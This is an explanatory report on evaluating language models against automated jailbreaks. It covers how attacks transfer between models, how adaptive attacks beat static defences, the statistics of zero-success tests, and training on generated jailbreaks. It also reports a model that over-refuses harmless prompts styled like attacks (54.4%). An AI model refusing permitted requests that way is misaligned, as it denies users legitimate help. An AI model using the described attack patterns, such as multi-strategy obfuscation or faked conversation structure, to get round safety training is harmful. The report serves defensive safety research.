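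Results also carry over unevenly between target models, which matters when a developer reuses prompts built against another model. The strongest H4RM3L programs against one model were rarely as strong against the others, and the ten best attacks on Llama 3 70B did not transfer even to Llama 3 8B. But attacks on an Anthropic or OpenAI model worked to some extent on the same company's other model, and the best attacks on any of the six models worked well on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

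Samvelyan and colleagues measured transfer between models directly. They allowed four answers per prompt and counted it as a success if a safety classifier found any of them harmful:

| Prompts found against | On Llama 2 7B | On Llama 3 8B | On Mistral 7B | On Vicuna 7B | On GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
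| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

The prompts found against Mistral succeeded on Llama 2 only 1% of the time, but those found against Llama 2 itself succeeded 95% of the time. A developer who tested Llama 2 with the Mistral prompts would have thought it almost immune. Prompts generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones, so a developer who has to reuse prompts found against another model should take them from the most resistant model available.

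Newer models also resist fixed attacks better than attacks that adapt. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that static obfuscation almost never worked on either model. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that refine their prompts over several attempts. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but once the attackers adapted, the rate exceeded 90% against most of the twelve.

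A lower ASR doesn't always mean that fewer methods work. Damianakis and Psounis describe a test of three prompt-injection defences. The defence that lowered the ASR most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of working attack methods. Narrow training can also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In another study they describe, adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the ASR of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

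Still, there is good evidence that some improvements carry over to other attacks. Training on WildJailbreak cut the success of human-written templates by 72%. It also protected against them better than the older public safety data did, even though that data included "Do Anything Now" prompts. Training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts lowered the ASR of PAIR, a different attack method, from 14% to 0%.

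Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, trained a small reasoning model on 1,000 generated jailbreaks, each with an explanation of how the attack hid its purpose and how to recognise it. The attack success rate fell on four benchmarks, for example from 54.2% to 4.4% on WildJailbreak and from 79.8% to 14.3% on HarmBench. Training on 1,000 examples with a stock refusal lowered the WildJailbreak rate only to 21.5%. What a model learns from an attack may therefore matter as much as how many attacks it sees. But these benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts, so they don't measure how well the trained model would resist a new search for attacks against it.

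How well one kind of example can stand in for another may depend on what a system has to learn. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to flag certain conversations. He trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. These are the median scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

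| What the probe detects | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Training on one kind of generated conversation was nearly enough to cover the other kinds for high-stakes situations, but instruction-following needed many kinds in the training data. For all three concepts, carry-over also looked better among generated conversations than among real ones.

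Detecting a type of conversation is a different task from resisting an attack, but developers could use a similar test to check whether results on some strategies carry over to others. They could set aside one family of strategies, predict the attack success rate against the target from results on the other families, and then test the family they set aside. If such predictions fail for listed strategies, developers have little reason to trust them for unlisted ones.

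### What zero successes in 300 attempts rule out

Suppose the publisher sends 300 combined prompts to the assistant and never gets the ending. If each prompt is an independent random draw from the teacher's output, and the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The publisher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker would still expect ten successes in 1,000 prompts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a success.

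The limit rises to 1.3% if the judge detects only 76% of real successes, as GPT-4 did in the H4RM3L study. If, in addition, only 69% of the prompts are usable, the limit for usable prompts is 1.9%. The limit is also higher if the prompts are not independent. For example, if the publisher uses ten rewrites of each of 30 requests, and all the rewrites of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%.

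Even a valid limit describes only the average over the teacher's output, so some combinations may still work every time. Padhi and colleagues had their teacher combine three strategies drawn at random from 24, which allows 2,024 sets. A test with 300 prompts can include at most 300 of these sets, or 15%. If ten of the sets always defeated the target and the others never did, the average success rate would be 0.5%, and the test would have a 23% chance of finding no successes. The publisher's 1% limit would be correct, but an attacker who knew one of the ten sets would succeed every time.

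If the generator cannot produce a combination, because a filter always discards it or the list lacks one of its strategies, the 300 results provide no evidence about that combination.

Damianakis and Psounis express this problem as an inequality. Let $R_c$ be the target's survival rate against the best attacker who is limited to class $c$ of techniques. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all classes and $S$ is the set that the test includes, then

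$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\ \geq\ \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}R_c.$$

A test that leaves out the class of attacks the target resists least overstates the target's worst-case safety, however thoroughly it covers the others. Giving an attacker more freedom may not solve this. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique that fakes the structure of a conversation. The general attacker apparently didn't explore that technique fully.

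Successes are much easier to interpret. If one of 300 prompts succeeds, the assistant has a weakness, whatever happened with the other 299. But someone has to verify the success. In a cybersecurity test by Samvelyan and colleagues, an automated judge counted every prompt as successful, while a human expert evaluation put the rate at 80% to 94%, depending on the target. People may also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an attacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

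A verified success proves that a weakness exists but gives little information about how common it is. One success in 300 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Resending the successful prompt several times would show whether it works reliably or only worked by chance.

### Refusing the style instead of the request

A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses everything that looks like an attack. In the WildTeaming experiment, the model trained only on harmful prompts refused 136 of 250 harmless prompts that resembled attacks (54.4%). A model whose training data also included harmless prompts of this kind refused four (1.6%). Including them in training raised the ASR on held-out generated prompts only slightly, from 0.2% to 1.7%.

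The two models differed much less on plain harmless questions. On XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but are safe, the model trained on harmful prompts alone refused 10.0% of the harmless questions, and the model trained on both kinds refused 8.8%. So the model trained on harmful prompts alone had probably learned to react to the style of the generated attacks, and an ordinary test of excessive refusals would not have revealed the problem.

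If the model trained on harmful prompts alone had learned to recognise the teacher's writing style, it would be less likely to refuse an attack written in another style. This may also explain why human-written templates often got past it. A developer can check for this by having the same teacher apply the same strategies to harmless requests, and reporting how many of them the target refuses alongside the ASR.

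### How developers use generated prompts

Developers use generated prompts for both training and testing. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. At IBM, Padhi and colleagues used generated prompts to train the Granite Guardian detector. They first applied their 24 strategies one at a time to each request, then drew three at random to test whether the teacher model could combine them accurately. In their description of the data, they do not report how often it did.

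People labelled about 2,000 pairs of generated prompts and answers for Granite Guardian. They recorded whether the text was safe and what kind of risk it contained, but not which strategies it used. Across the project's human labelling, annotators agreed less often on whether a prompt was a jailbreak than on any other category, such as violence or bias.

Training a detector requires less of the teacher than testing a model does. A prompt that contains only one of its three assigned strategies can still be a good training example if it is harmful and correctly labeled. Developers can evaluate the finished detector on separate data. On public benchmarks of harmful content, Granite Guardian scored 0.871 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

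Large developers combine generated prompts with other testing methods. In a 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic lists evaluations with harmful and harmless requests, external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning from an Anthropic system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". They also report that Google DeepMind rewards its automated red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques instead of new wordings.

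OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how much a model's apparent safety can depend on the test. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some entire datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out tests. It resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's attempts when GPT-Red searched for new attacks in scenarios from the 2025 challenge. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from that challenge, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. The people who wrote those attacks could not have adapted them to GPT-5.6, which came later, whereas GPT-Red could test its attacks on the model and revise them.
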